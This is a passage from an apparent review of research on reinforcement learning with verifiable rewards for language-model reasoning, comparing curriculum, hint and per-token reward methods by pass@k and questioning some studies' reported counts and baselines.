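The curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025, both trained models solved 23.3 per cent of the problems with 32 attempts, and the starting model solved 8.9. With 256 attempts, the starting model and the ordinary RLVR model both solved 26.7 per cent, while the curriculum model solved 45.6. However, ordinary RLVR had a higher pass@256 than the curriculum for Qwen3-8B on two of the three tests.

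Across the five models, Cai and colleagues count 538 cases in which a starting model failed all 256 attempts at a problem. Training made 226 of these solvable, but 350 cases were unsolved afterward, which implies that 38 went from solved to unsolved. These counts are approximate at best, since the published pass@256 scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply 53 unsolved problems, while the count gives 86.

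Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B had a pass@1 of only 20.3 per cent on MATH500, while the much smaller Qwen3 model in Zhu and Han's study scored 83.5 per cent on the same test. Many of Qwen3-8B's attempts may have been cut off or had answers in the wrong format, in which case part of its gain came from learning to finish and format its answers. Cai and colleagues also did not measure the effect of the teacher solutions without the later reinforcement learning, so the contribution of each stage is unknown.

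### Reinforcement learning, sparse rewards or the choice of problems

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) shows theoretically why the type of reward can matter so much, using a simplified model that must produce the one correct sequence of N tokens. If the starting model gives this sequence a probability α, the number of reward checks needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If the starting model does little better than guess, that number can grow exponentially with N when the reward is for the whole sequence. Rewarding each token separately avoids this exponential growth. With 20 tokens and ten options for each, blind guessing finds the whole sequence about once in 10^20 attempts, but checking one token at a time takes at most 200 trials.

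This supports the view that sparse rewards are the obstacle, but the step-by-step reward also contains far more information. Whoever provides it must recognise a correct step before the solution is complete. The test cases in DELTA came close to this with little effort, whereas the AIME reward required a worked solution to that particular problem. When nobody knows the steps in advance, an AI judge can estimate progress, but this has been less successful so far. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge without the reference answers improved a small model trained on problems it mostly failed, but rewards based on those answers worked better.

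Easier problems give the model practice at a procedure that the hard problem also requires. The reward can stay sparse because the model earns it on the easier problems first. Hints let the model start from a point it would rarely reach alone, and training can then make the remaining steps reliable. *LatentRevise* (2026) relies less on outside solutions. It revises the model's own failed attempts and reports that training on the recovered ones improves pass@1 and pass@k.

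The ceiling therefore depends on the training setup rather than on reinforcement learning itself. In the factory puzzles, GRPO failed with one reward but succeeded after a warm-up with another. In the graph task, it failed when trained only on hard graphs but succeeded when the training set included suitable easier ones. The ceiling is real when the model learns only from its own attempts, gets no credit for partial progress and has no useful easier problems. Yue and colleagues' claim is most convincing under these conditions, although even then a long run may find rare successes that a test of 256 attempts missed.

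Removing one obstacle can also expose another. Partial credit did not make the PREPEND puzzles learnable. Zhu and Han's model still failed all eight attempts at about 15 per cent of the problems when the prompt contained the teacher's whole solution, which suggests that it could not reliably follow the solution.
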